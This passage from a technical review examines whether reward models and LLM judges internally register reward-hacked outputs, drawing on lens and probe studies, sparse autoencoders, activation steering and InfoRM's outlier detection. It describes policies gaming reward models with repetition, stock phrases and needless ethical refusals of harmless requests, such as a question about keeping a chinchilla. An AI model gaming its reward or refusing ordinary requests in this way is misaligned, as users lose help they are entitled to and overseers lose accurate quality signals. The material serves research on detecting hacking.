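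One can track the gap between the values of two responses from the first layer to the last. If the model initially scored a hacked response lower than a good one but ended up scoring it higher, the gap, measured as hacked minus good, would change from negative to positive. It might be −1.0 halfway through the network, −0.4 at three quarters, and +0.8 at the end.

Nadaf ran the lens on about 695 preference pairs in each of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. He summarised each trace by the depth at which the gap first reached half its final value. The average depths for the four kinds of pair he tested ranged from 0.90 to 0.93 of the way through the network in Skywork and from 0.64 to 0.78 in ArmoRM.

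These figures can't show whether a hack scored low at first. In the invented trace above, the measure would record only the late point at which the gap passed +0.4, not the long negative stretch before it. A gap that stayed near zero until the last few layers would give the same figure. Nadaf used ordinary benchmark pairs and reports no traces for hacked outputs, so the most direct experiment on this question remains to be done, although the lens takes only about five seconds per pair.

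A flat early trace from the Reward Lens is only weak evidence that the early layers lack information about quality. Training fitted w to the last layer, and earlier layers may represent quality along directions that w doesn't pick up. Researchers who use the same technique on ordinary language models fit a separate correction for each layer to address this, but the Reward Lens has no such correction. A probe trained separately at each layer would be more sensitive.

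ArmoRM computes 19 scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, while the lens uses a plain average of the 19 weight vectors. Nadaf attributes the earlier and more variable depths in ArmoRM to its design. They could also arise because the lens uses a different direction from the one ArmoRM uses for a given prompt.

Even if a trace showed a hack's score rising late, the block where it rises may not be the cause, because Nadaf found that a block's contribution to the score poorly matches the effect of swapping its activations. For one Skywork pair, the last three feed-forward blocks made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), yet swapping their activations had almost no effect. The largest effects came from the first two layers, where swapping a single block moved the score by up to 30 points.

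Part of this mismatch probably comes from the swap. The software copies activations position by position between two different texts, so an early block receives values computed for other words, and every later block works from scrambled input. The evidence is also slight, because Nadaf calculated each correlation on a single pair, with three pairs per model. The individual values range from −0.445 to +0.125, which is enough to show that contribution is an unreliable guide to cause, but not to establish a negative relationship.

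The library's "hacking probes" are one to three pairs of test responses for each of five traits, such as flattery or heavy formatting. They record only which response scores higher, not what the reward model represents internally, so they are not probes in the sense used here. In two pairs that contrasted a hedged answer with a confident one, Skywork gave the higher score to the hedged answer and ArmoRM to the confident one.

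### Sparse features

A probe finds only the property that its labels describe. Sparse autoencoders let researchers look without choosing a property first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, often with 16,000 entries or more. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope it will correspond to one recognisable property of the text. They usually name a feature by showing a language model passages in which it is active.

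This would suit the question well if applied to the last layer of a reward model. If feature i has direction d_i, each unit of its activation adds w·d_i to the reconstructed score. A feature that is reliably active on hacked outputs but has w·d_i close to zero would be a sign of low quality that has almost no effect on the score. Nadaf's library can calculate w·d_i, but he lists the experiment as future work.

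Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around such features. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states from halfway through a Llama 3 language model and discarded the later layers. They then put a linear reward head directly on the features and trained it, together with the remaining layers, on about 80,000 preference pairs. SARM's score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. On RewardBench 2, the best version scored 73.6, against 71.8 for a conventional model, Skywork-Llama-8B. It scored 68.4 when the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one, so features learned from an ordinary language model on general text helped predict human preferences.

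Some features have the meanings one would hope for. For example, a feature that is active on advice about theft and hacking has a negative weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, the scores of safe responses to dangerous requests rose and other scores hardly changed. This result is close to guaranteed in this architecture because the score is linear in the features, so changing a weight affects only responses in which that feature is active. It shows that the safety feature was active mainly on the intended responses.

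Their examples also show that a feature's description can fit it loosely. GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions, summarised one positively weighted feature as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but one of the three passages illustrating it is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. If the feature rewards that line in any context, a policy could raise its score by adding the line to every response. This is untested, because the researchers trained no policy against SARM and tested no hacked outputs.

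Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied conventional reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained on safety data. They fitted an autoencoder three quarters of the way through each network and looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o then rated each feature's relevance to safety, and they kept 32. They used the activity of these features to score every training pair by how much safer the preferred response looked than the rejected one.

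Researchers tested the features by training new reward models on altered data. Reversing the human label on the 5% of pairs with the largest safety difference cut the 3-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy from 94.9% to 75.1% and slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary chat. Reversing 5% at random lowered safety accuracy by about one point. The features can clearly be used to find the pairs that teach safety. But this doesn't establish that the original model relied on those features to compute its scores, because the experiment tested what new models learn from the data.

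A second experiment comes closer to a conflict between an internal signal and an external judgement. Shi and colleagues deleted the pairs in which the features favoured the preferred response least, including any in which they favoured the rejected one. Deleting 4% of the data this way raised the larger model's safety accuracy to 96.5%, while deleting 4% at random left it at 94.3%. In some of the deleted pairs, the features may have been right and the human label wrong. But the features would then conflict with the raters' judgement, whereas in a hack that the model had registered, they would conflict with the model's own score. *SAFER* includes no hacked outputs either.

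ArmoRM produces 19 scores, each named for a quality such as helpfulness or safety. If these names are accurate, the scores could flag a response with a high total but low correctness, with no need for a probe. But in most preference pairs the better response is better in several ways at once, so a score named for one quality can predict people's choices by tracking another. Nadaf estimated directions for four qualities in ArmoRM, and their cosines with one another ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, which suggests considerable overlap. Researchers need pairs that differ in one quality and little else to validate the score named for it. Before using that score against hacking, they would also need to know that it stays accurate on responses that a policy has optimised.

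### Controls

A probe's success at separating good from bad responses may come from the probe itself or from the dataset, and researchers can check for both. A control task keeps the hidden states and the probe but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones, for instance by tossing a coin for each prompt and giving every response to that prompt the same label. If the probe predicts these labels for further responses to the same prompts, it has enough capacity to memorise the prompts, and it may have done the same with the real labels. Testing the probe on prompts it has never seen rules out this explanation.

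Datasets are harder to control, because good and bad responses nearly always differ in more than quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, which a language model had produced during reinforcement learning. They measured how well the two groups separated with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap completely and 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The score was 0.005 over all 16,384 features, and 0.79 on the same solutions after they kept only the features that distinguished the groups and mapped them into a low-dimensional space.

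Much of that jump comes from choosing features for how well they separate the groups and then reporting that separation. This is a more extreme form of the selection that inflated the result for Luo and colleagues' best direction out of 100. Nagilla and colleagues then examined what the chosen features had picked up. A classifier that used only words and phrases from the text, with no hidden states, reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out data. Another reached 0.70 using only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section had been closed, and whether it contained a boxed final answer. 99% of the good solutions had a boxed answer, as did 69% of the bad ones.

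Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly register whether a solution is complete. Completeness is certainly a large confound, but their figures don't show how large. The estimate of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20 either way, and the word classifier still scored 0.83 without the answer-formatting cues, so the two groups must also differ in other vocabulary. The controls do show that someone could sort these solutions fairly well without following the reasoning. A probe on hidden states would have to beat the text classifier on the same held-out solutions before its accuracy was evidence of anything beyond surface differences in the text, and they don't report that comparison.

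Their hidden states came from a language model, but the same problem applies to reward models. Hacked outputs tend to have conspicuous patterns, like the triple question marks in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, and a probe could detect them perfectly from punctuation alone. A control would remove or balance the known patterns and test the probe on hacks from a different training run. If the probe stayed accurate on outputs that hacked the reward model in some other way, punctuation would not be enough to explain its accuracy.

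## LLM judges whose activations are more accurate than their verdicts

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates responses by generating text. It keeps the output matrix that developers remove when they build a reward model, so it can answer prompts such as "Which answer is better, A or B?" or "Rate this answer from 1 to 10". Developers can turn its reply into a numerical reward for training a policy, such as the rating itself or the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed alternative. A judge can therefore do the same job as a scalar reward model, and a policy can hack it in the same way.

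The verdict also comes from the hidden state by a similar calculation. Let u_A and u_B be the rows of the output matrix for the words "A" and "B", and let h be the final hidden state, after normalisation, at the point where the judge is about to answer. Then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B)·h

The vector u_A − u_B has the same role in a judge as the reward head w has in a reward model, so a judge could likewise represent a fault in answer A and still choose A.

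A reward model scores one response at a time, whereas a judge often compares two in the same prompt, and its verdict can depend on which comes first. Researchers usually correct for this by running the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. Developers also don't have to train a judge on human comparisons. Without that training, the verdict isn't meant to predict any rater's approval, so the distinction between rater-approved and rater-rejected hacks is harder to apply.

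### Wrong verdicts from informative hidden states

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared verdicts with activations in 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one. Averaged over both answer orders, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, and 72% of the judges did worse than guessing. On the easy pairs, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%. Without the averaging, agreement on the adversarial pairs was higher, at 48.3%, because the judges' position bias partly masked their length bias. The judges' confidence on the adversarial pairs was negatively correlated with being right.

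The researchers then froze the judges and trained two small probes on the human labels. The lens probe receives one number per layer, which is the verdict the judge would give if its computation stopped there, so for a judge with 40 layers it has 40 weights and a constant. (Nadaf's Reward Lens reads each layer in the same way, but with a reward head.) The hidden-state probe receives the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers. On pairs held out from training, the lens probe agreed with the human labels 75.8% of the time and the hidden-state probe 84.6%.

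The probes can't have done this just by reversing the verdicts, because the verdicts are right 45.6% of the time and reversing them would raise that to only 54.4%. The probes must have used information in the activations that the verdicts don't convey.

### Did the probe learn length?

The probe could be picking up something trivial, such as answer length. Always choosing the shorter answer agrees with the human labels on 79.9% of these pairs, so a probe that only estimated length would score well, even higher than the lens probe.

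Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by measuring nine surface features of the answers, covering length, position, formatting and wording. Before training the probe, they used regression to subtract whatever these features predicted about the activations. The hidden-state probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels, and the lens probe reached 61.0%, compared with 50.0%. For all 50 judges, the controlled probe beat its shuffled version.

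The second control is a subset of pairs balanced for length, where preferring the shorter answer no longer improves accuracy. On this subset, the probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict 48.2%. The two controls give almost the same figure, which makes it more credible because they work differently. Regression normally removes only what the surface features predict linearly, while balancing the pairs doesn't assume a linear relationship.

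So the probe learned more than length, but the controls removed nearly half of its margin over chance. Some of what they removed may be information about quality that correlates with length on this benchmark. The remaining signal is moderate and gives the wrong answer on almost a third of the pairs. Surface markers outside the nine could account for part of it, and the researchers limit their claim to the features they measured.

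### When the gap disappears

LLMBar's adversarial pairs are designed to mislead judges, so the more ordinary benchmarks are a better guide to how common the gap is. The results below are averages over the same 50 judges. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length only | Raw verdict | Both orders averaged | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
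|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
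| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The lens probe was more accurate than the raw verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 11.7 percentage points on average. On HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, the gain was 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero when related models count as one family.

The raw verdict is a weak baseline, however, because asking the judge twice and averaging its verdicts is easy and needs no labels. Against the averaged verdict, the lens probe gained 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, but only about 1 to 5 on four other benchmarks, and was slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. Most of the evidence for a large gap therefore comes from LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

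Mukherjee and Sitaram call the length-only classifier's accuracy the surface-confound score. They propose using it to decide whether a judge's activations are worth reading, since it requires only a small labelled sample and no access to the judge. Across the eight benchmarks, the score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the raw verdict. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and it is still 0.90 after controlling for the judges' average accuracy. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading the activations when the score is above about 0.75.

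The researchers interpret the correlation to mean that internal information helps most where surface features cause wrong verdicts. But the gains in this calculation come from probes that lack the surface controls and can therefore use length. Any probe that can use length will gain most on benchmarks where length best predicts the label, even if the judge has no other unused information. On RewardBench 2, length alone beats both probes, and with the surface features removed, the probe beat shuffled labels by only 8.6 points. Some signal survived on all four benchmarks where the researchers applied the full control, so length isn't the whole explanation. Still, the score is better at predicting when a probe will help than how much information a judge represents but doesn't use in its verdict.

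The researchers also predicted that activations would lose their advantage over verdicts when a judge grades a single answer against a rubric, because there is no rival answer whose length or position could bias the comparison. They tested this on two sets of human-graded responses in Indian languages, with 80 graded items each, and found no advantage from the activations. However, both the judges' grades (correlations of −0.006 and 0.013) and the probes' predictions (0.017 and −0.053) were almost uncorrelated with the human grades. It therefore seems more likely that neither method found a usable signal than that the judges' grades conveyed everything the judges had represented.

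Single-answer grading matters here because a reward model also scores one answer at a time, but the evidence on it is mixed. Mukherjee and Sitaram note that Lai and colleagues (2025) improved single-answer grading by combining score predictions from several layers. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that reading the activations helps whenever the error enters at the output stage, and that surface features are only one cause of such errors.

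### Where the verdict forms

To find out what affects the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges during inference. In the main experiment, they ran a judge on a pair of answers, then ran it again with the answers swapped. They copied one layer's hidden state at the answering position from the swapped run into the original run and let the remaining layers run as usual. They repeated this at ten depths and recorded the earliest depth at which the edit changed the verdict for most pairs.

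The edit worked at a median depth of 0.58 of the way through the network. A lens that converts each layer's hidden state into a verdict first matched the final verdict at a median depth of about 0.91. The edit worked at an earlier depth than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The middle layers therefore contain information that determines the verdict, and later layers can use it even though the lens cannot yet decode it. The depths are approximate because the researchers tested only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

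This experiment shows that the hidden state as a whole affects the verdict. The copied state includes the judge's biases along with anything it represents about quality, so the result doesn't show that the signal found by the probe had any effect. The depth at which a judge's verdict could be changed also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much more accurate the probe was than that judge.

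More specific edits targeted the biases. Disabling a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. The researchers also found a length direction in each judge and projected it out, which changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. The judges' agreement with the human labels did not change.

That last result is evidence against the simple explanation that the judge forms a correct assessment but length bias outweighs it. If so, removing the bias should have corrected the judgment, as it did for padded mathematics solutions in three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The untrained lens was also wrong at every depth on the adversarial pairs, so there is no sign of an early correct verdict that later layers overrode. A correct assessment could still exist in a form that the lens can't read.

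In a comparison of six judges on four benchmarks, prompting the judges to ignore length and position raised their average accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%, still below the lens probe's 68.2%.

Because they have not shown causal use, Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid saying that a judge "knows" which answer is better.

### Steering a judge's score

Researchers can also study a judge's errors by causing them on purpose. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges rate single answers from 1 to 10, then added cues irrelevant to quality, such as a note that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". In Llama-3.1-8B, such negative notes lowered the average score from 5.84 to 4.28. Notes saying that most reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered it, to 5.38.

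The researchers estimated a direction for each type of cue from the difference that the cue made to the hidden state. Like the researchers behind HARVE, they used only pairs in which the score had moved in the expected direction, here by around 2 points or more. They then intervened at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for the cue, and α sets the size and sign of the edit. Adding v while the judge read an answer without the cue reproduced the drop in scores. Subtracting v while the judge read an answer with the cue returned the scores close to their original level. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching direction but several times that of a random one, so the cues seem to act through directions that partly overlap.

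The directions in these experiments come from the judge's own scores, so the experiments avoid the probes' weakness of relying on human judgments of which answer is better. They show that a direction in the hidden state is enough to produce or remove a biased score. Xu and colleagues don't claim that the judge normally uses this direction to score answers.

Subtracting the vector restores the score that the judge gave before the cue, but that score may have been wrong. Subtracting the same vector could also restore the average score by adding roughly the same number of points to every answer, whether or not the judge had kept track of each answer's quality. To guard against crude damage, the researchers required the edited scores to preserve the ranking of answers at least as well as a comparable edit to the text, but they didn't test whether the scores were more accurate.

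However, a linear classifier that used only projections onto these directions could predict whether a cue would lower the score by at least 1 point. Its AUC was 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not trained on, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read the text. A larger set of features did better on familiar benchmarks but worse on new ones (AUC 0.75). The hidden state can therefore help predict whether the score will be distorted, which could be useful even if it contains no better estimate of the answer's quality.

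### What the reward models showed

The evidence closest to this report's question is a short passage in an appendix to *Opening LLM Judges*. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested nine scalar reward models, including ArmoRM, two Skywork models and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.055 with the human labels, while a reading from the best middle layer had a correlation of 0.355.

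If this holds up, the middle layers of a reward model can represent human preferences more accurately than its final score does. A policy could then find responses that the middle layers rank low and the final score ranks high. Reward models are trained to predict human preferences, so this discrepancy would be a failure at the task they were trained for, which might not be true of a similar discrepancy in an LLM judge.

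The result needs much more detail before it can support that conclusion. The appendix doesn't break it down by model or benchmark, and it reports neither the number of pairs nor any surface controls for these models. A score correlation near zero suggests an unusually hard set of pairs, since the eight reward models in the HARVE study preferred the better response at least 67.5% of the time before any editing. Choosing the best layer also inflates the reported correlation of 0.355. With 100 pairs, for example, the best of 30 unrelated and useless layers would reach about 0.2 by chance. The reported value is higher, but if the pairs were adversarial in the same way as LLMBar's, length could explain much of the difference.

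Nadaf's measurements are compatible with the finding. The gap between good and bad responses grew in the late layers of one of the same Skywork models, but even a small gap in a middle layer can put two responses in the right order, and a rank correlation depends only on order.

The researchers also edited the activations of five of the reward models. As in the judges, a component's direct contribution to the output poorly predicted the effect of disabling it (correlation 0.32). This supports Nadaf's warning about contributions with evidence from more models. The researchers report no experiment that changed the middle-layer signal and measured whether the final score moved towards the human labels.

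### Is the probe a new judge?

A probe trained on human labels might recover an assessment the judge had already made, or it might produce a new one from the judge's features. Suppose a judge represents that an answer is well organised and that it ignores half of the question, but gives the omission no weight when it compares answers. If people dislike omissions, a probe trained on their preferences will learn from the labels to score the answer lower, even though the judge had not counted the omission against it.

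The mathematics supports this objection. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, trained probes on pairs of prompts that were identical except for the last word. One ended by stating that Choice 1 was better, the other that Choice 2 was. Their supervised probe calculates

P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w·(h₁ − h₂))

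where h₁ and h₂ are the centred hidden states for the two endings. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with w as the reward head. Training such a probe on human preferences is the same operation as training a reward head on a frozen language model, and developers would call the result a new reward model.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example of a new judge. Their method, INSPECTOR, uses models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that are poor judges when prompted. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, rated solutions to mathematics and science problems on aspects such as logic and fluency. The researchers then trained probes on the small models' hidden states to predict DeepSeek's ratings. For the logic of solutions to MATH problems, prompting Qwen3-1.7B to separate high ratings from low ones gave an F1 score of 51.3, while a probe on the same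 model reached 83.7. (F1 combines how many of the predicted cases are right with how many of the real cases are found, and 100 is perfect.)

Li and colleagues argue that evaluating text takes less capacity than generating it, so a small model can internally represent an evaluation that it can't express in its output. Their results show that the small models had useful features. But the probes learned to imitate DeepSeek, so the evaluation they produce is a copy of DeepSeek's judgment, computed from the small models' features.

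The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. The researchers trained probes for Qwen3-1.7B on one of two mathematics datasets and tested them on the other, for five aspects of quality. In the high-or-low task, F1 ranged from 23.6 to 62.9, compared with 72.1 to 92.7 when training and test data came from the same dataset. A classifier that always predicted a low rating would score about 45 on data with the same balance of ratings, and only four of the ten transfer results were clearly better than that. If the probes were detecting the model's general assessment of a solution, their scores should fall less when the mathematics problems change.

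Mukherjee and Sitaram found the same weakness. When they tested probes on each of the eight benchmarks after training on the others, the probes beat the judge's verdict on only one. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2. If that loss is measured from the raw verdict, as their other gains are, the probe's accuracy would be about 33%, well below chance. A probe can be that wrong only if it relies on a feature whose correlation with the right answer reverses on the new benchmark.

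Their comparison with fine-tuning also fits the objection. They used 256 human labels to train the lens probe and to fine-tune the judge itself with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute. Across four judges on LLMBar, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 77.4% with the probe and to 88.1% with LoRA. The gain from LoRA doesn't show that the judge already held the more accurate opinions. But the probe learns much less, and 41 parameters and 256 labels aren't enough to teach a model to evaluate text from scratch. The judge must have done most of the feature extraction itself, even if training the probe determined how to weigh the features.

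A probe trained on 49 judges and applied to the one left out beat that judge's own verdict by 8 points on LLMBar, without any labels for the new judge. The method gave no gain on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2. The LLMBar result is slight evidence against the objection, because it suggests that judges represent the relevant information in similar ways, but it doesn't show that any of them treated that information as a reason to prefer one answer.

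Maiya and colleagues provide better evidence that the judge has an assessment of its own. They also built probes without human labels, taking the centred differences h₁ − h₂ for many questions and keeping the first direction from a principal component analysis like the one Luo and colleagues used. Centring removes the average effect of ending on "1" or "2", and subtraction cancels what the two prompts share. The researchers expect the largest remaining difference to be whether the stated choice agrees with what the model represents as correct. The analysis doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so someone still has to supply that.

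The researchers tested these label-free probes on six datasets covering text quality and common sense, using models from four families. The probes agreed with the human labels better than the models' prompted verdicts did, even when those verdicts were averaged over both orders. The one exception was a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Training on human labels therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. However, the prompted verdicts came directly from the probabilities of "1" and "2", and the researchers expect the gap may shrink as newer models follow instructions better.

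The label-free probes also transferred well. In Llama-3.1-70B, a direction estimated from the quality of news summaries identified the sensible ending of a short story with an F1 of 99, compared with 78 for a supervised probe trained on the same summaries. Label-free directions from different datasets mostly had absolute cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another, while those of the supervised probes clustered around zero. Training on human labels seems to make a probe learn whatever predicts preference in one dataset, whereas the label-free method finds much the same direction across datasets.

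On LLMBar, Maiya and colleagues fitted their probes to the ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones. Accuracy fell for both the probes and prompting, but in Llama-3.1-70B it fell less for the probes on all but one of the adversarial subsets. This test is stricter than training and testing on adversarial pairs, because the probes could not learn from their training data that the worse-looking answer in an adversarial pair is usually the better one.

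The shared axis may not represent the judge's own opinion. Maiya and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these features causally to represent a judgement, and that a prompt such as "You are a smart professor" can change a probe's accuracy considerably. The axis may therefore track the view of whatever character the prompt evokes, and a model could represent several such views at once.

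Label-free probes are closer to the judge's own assessment, which is a disadvantage for detecting hacked outputs. If both the judge's verdict and its internal assessment rate a bad response too highly, a label-free probe will probably do so too. A probe trained on human labels can still learn to penalise the fault, as long as the hidden states represent it. The label-free probes' losses on adversarial pairs suggest that the internal assessment can be wrong in this way at least some of the time. None of the four studies measured how often this happens with responses that a policy has optimised against the judge.

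## Detecting hacked outputs as outliers in latent space

A probe trained on labelled hacks can miss new kinds of hack, which a policy under optimisation tends to find. Outlier detection needs no labels. Researchers record the hidden states of ordinary responses and flag any response whose hidden state is far from those states. Yu and colleagues did this with a network that predicted typical hidden states.

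In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the reward model so that it compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. They found that hacked outputs were outliers among these vectors. Most of the evidence comes from a 2025 extension, in which Miao and colleagues introduced a better measure of distance and tested more language models.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

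In a standard reward model, the head computes the score from a final hidden state of several thousand numbers. InfoRM first compresses that state into a latent vector s of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network called the decoder computes the score from s alone. To produce s, an encoder layer turns the hidden state into a mean and a spread for each coordinate. During training, the model samples s from normal distributions with those means and spreads.

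The latent vector should keep what predicts human preference and lose everything else. Miao and colleagues express this as

maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S the latent vector, and Y the record of which response people preferred. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when the latent vector helps to predict the preference. The second is the information about the text that remains in the latent vector once the preference is known, and β sets how much that information costs.

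Neither quantity is practical to compute for long texts, so training maximises a lower bound:

log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − β (KL⁺ + KL⁻)

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. The two KL terms, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected response, measure how far the distribution of s is from a fixed normal distribution that is the same for every text. For a single coordinate with mean m and spread v,

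KL = ½ (m² + v² − 1 − ln v²)

This penalty is zero when m = 0 and v = 1, and the coordinate is then noise unrelated to the response. Suppose a coordinate has mean 2 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is then about 2.32 per response before weighting, or 0.46 for the pair with β = 0.1, the best setting in the 2025 experiments. If the coordinate widens the gap between the scores from 0 to 2, the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. This reduction of about 0.57 is larger than the weighted penalty, so the coordinate is worth keeping. With β = 0.2, the penalty would exceed the reduction, and training would make the coordinate noisier or drop it.

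The bound penalizes all the information in s, including information that is relevant to preference. A feature, even a spurious one, can survive if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. If the people who compared the training responses usually preferred the longer one, length helps to predict their choices, and no term in the objective penalizes length for being spurious. Still, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model, so the bottleneck does seem to weaken this bias.

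The compression did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, a reward model based on Llama2-7B was right 73.7% of the time with the bottleneck and 73.6% without it. On four outside benchmarks, InfoRM beat the standard model by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points for every language model tested. Predicting these preferences evidently does not require most of the information in a final hidden state.

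### From distance to a p-value

The 2025 detection method has five steps.

1. Collect responses from the SFT model and from the policy, run them through InfoRM, and record their latent vectors.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the SFT vectors. The covariance matrix describes how much they vary in each direction.
3. For each of the policy's responses, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures distance relative to how much the SFT responses vary in that direction.
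4. Convert D² into a p-value, the share of ordinary responses that would be at least this far out. If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, their D² values follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate.
5. Report the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. Miao and colleagues call this the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

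Suppose a latent space has two coordinates and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so SFT responses have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. With two coordinates, the p-value is e^(−D²/2).

| Deviation from the SFT mean | Ordinary distance | D² | p-value | Flagged at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4.00 | 16/4 + 0 = 4 | 0.135 | No |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17 | 0.0002 | Yes |

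The second response is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations from the mean along a coordinate that hardly varies. Real hacks seem to behave like this. Miao and colleagues found that hacked and normal responses from Llama2-7B policies overlapped heavily in ordinary distance, and only the Mahalanobis distance separated them clearly. The hacked responses differed in directions in which SFT responses vary little, and it is unclear how much the reward score depends on those directions.

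In a larger latent space, a single extreme coordinate has less effect on the test result. With 128 coordinates, an ordinary response has an average D² of 128, and the cutoff for p = 0.01 is about 168. A response that was five standard deviations out in one coordinate and average in the rest would have a D² of about 152, so the test would not flag it.

The 2024 version used a cruder measure, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). It groups the policy's responses into clusters, multiplies the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response by the number of responses in the cluster, and adds up the results. CSI has no natural scale, since 100 responses at a distance of 6 give the same value as 300 at a distance of 2. A p-value is easier to interpret if the assumption behind it holds.

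Before the chi-squared test, Miao and colleagues discard samples that lie outside a high-probability ellipsoid, which they describe as enforcing approximate normality. Removing the most distant SFT responses makes the estimated covariance too small, which makes every distance too large. If the data in the two-coordinate example were normal and the filter kept the innermost 90%, about 3% of ordinary SFT responses would get a p-value below 0.01, rather than 1%. They also pass the latent vectors through a further mapping that preserves local structure and, by their account, makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. If they chose or fitted that mapping using the hacked responses, some of the separation would be an artifact of that choice or fit.

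These adjustments matter more for judging a single response than for tracking a training run, where the same baseline applies at every step and a sudden rise is still visible. Suppose 20 of a policy's 1,000 responses are hacked. A detector that catches all 20 but also flags 3% of normal responses would flag about 49 responses, 29 of them normal.

### What the experiments found

In these experiments, a policy trained against a standard reward model refused on ethical grounds when a user asked for information about keeping a chinchilla as a pet, then repeated advice about reaching out for support. It gave much the same reply to a question about putting out food for wild deer. Hardly any labeller would have preferred these replies to a helpful answer, so they are rater-rejected hacks.

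Miao and colleagues trained policies based on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and collected their responses to prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In the plots for every model and dataset, the hacked responses lie well away from the SFT responses, while the trained policies' normal responses lie among the SFT responses.

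MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. MOP is a count of outliers, so the rise by itself shows only that outliers appeared. Comparisons by GPT-4 of the policy's responses with the SFT model's are better evidence that something had gone wrong. Policies trained against a standard reward model did worse in these comparisons late in training. The researchers also used MOP to decide when to stop training a Llama2-7B policy. Stopping early gave a better policy than either training to the end or applying the usual penalty for departing from the SFT model's word probabilities.

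So the distance is a useful warning sign of hacking in a training run. The evidence about individual responses is weaker, because it consists of scatter plots and histograms, with no detection accuracy or false-positive rate. It also doesn't include a comparison with a detector that uses only the text. Such a detector might do as well, since severe repetition and stock refusals are easy to find by counting phrases.

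The fifteen datasets provide less evidence than fifteen independent tests would, because the same few policies answered all the prompts. A policy that has learned to refuse almost everything will give similar refusals on every dataset. GPT-4 labeled each response using only the prompt and the response itself, so its labels identify bad responses whether or not they scored high.

### Two reward models, one hack

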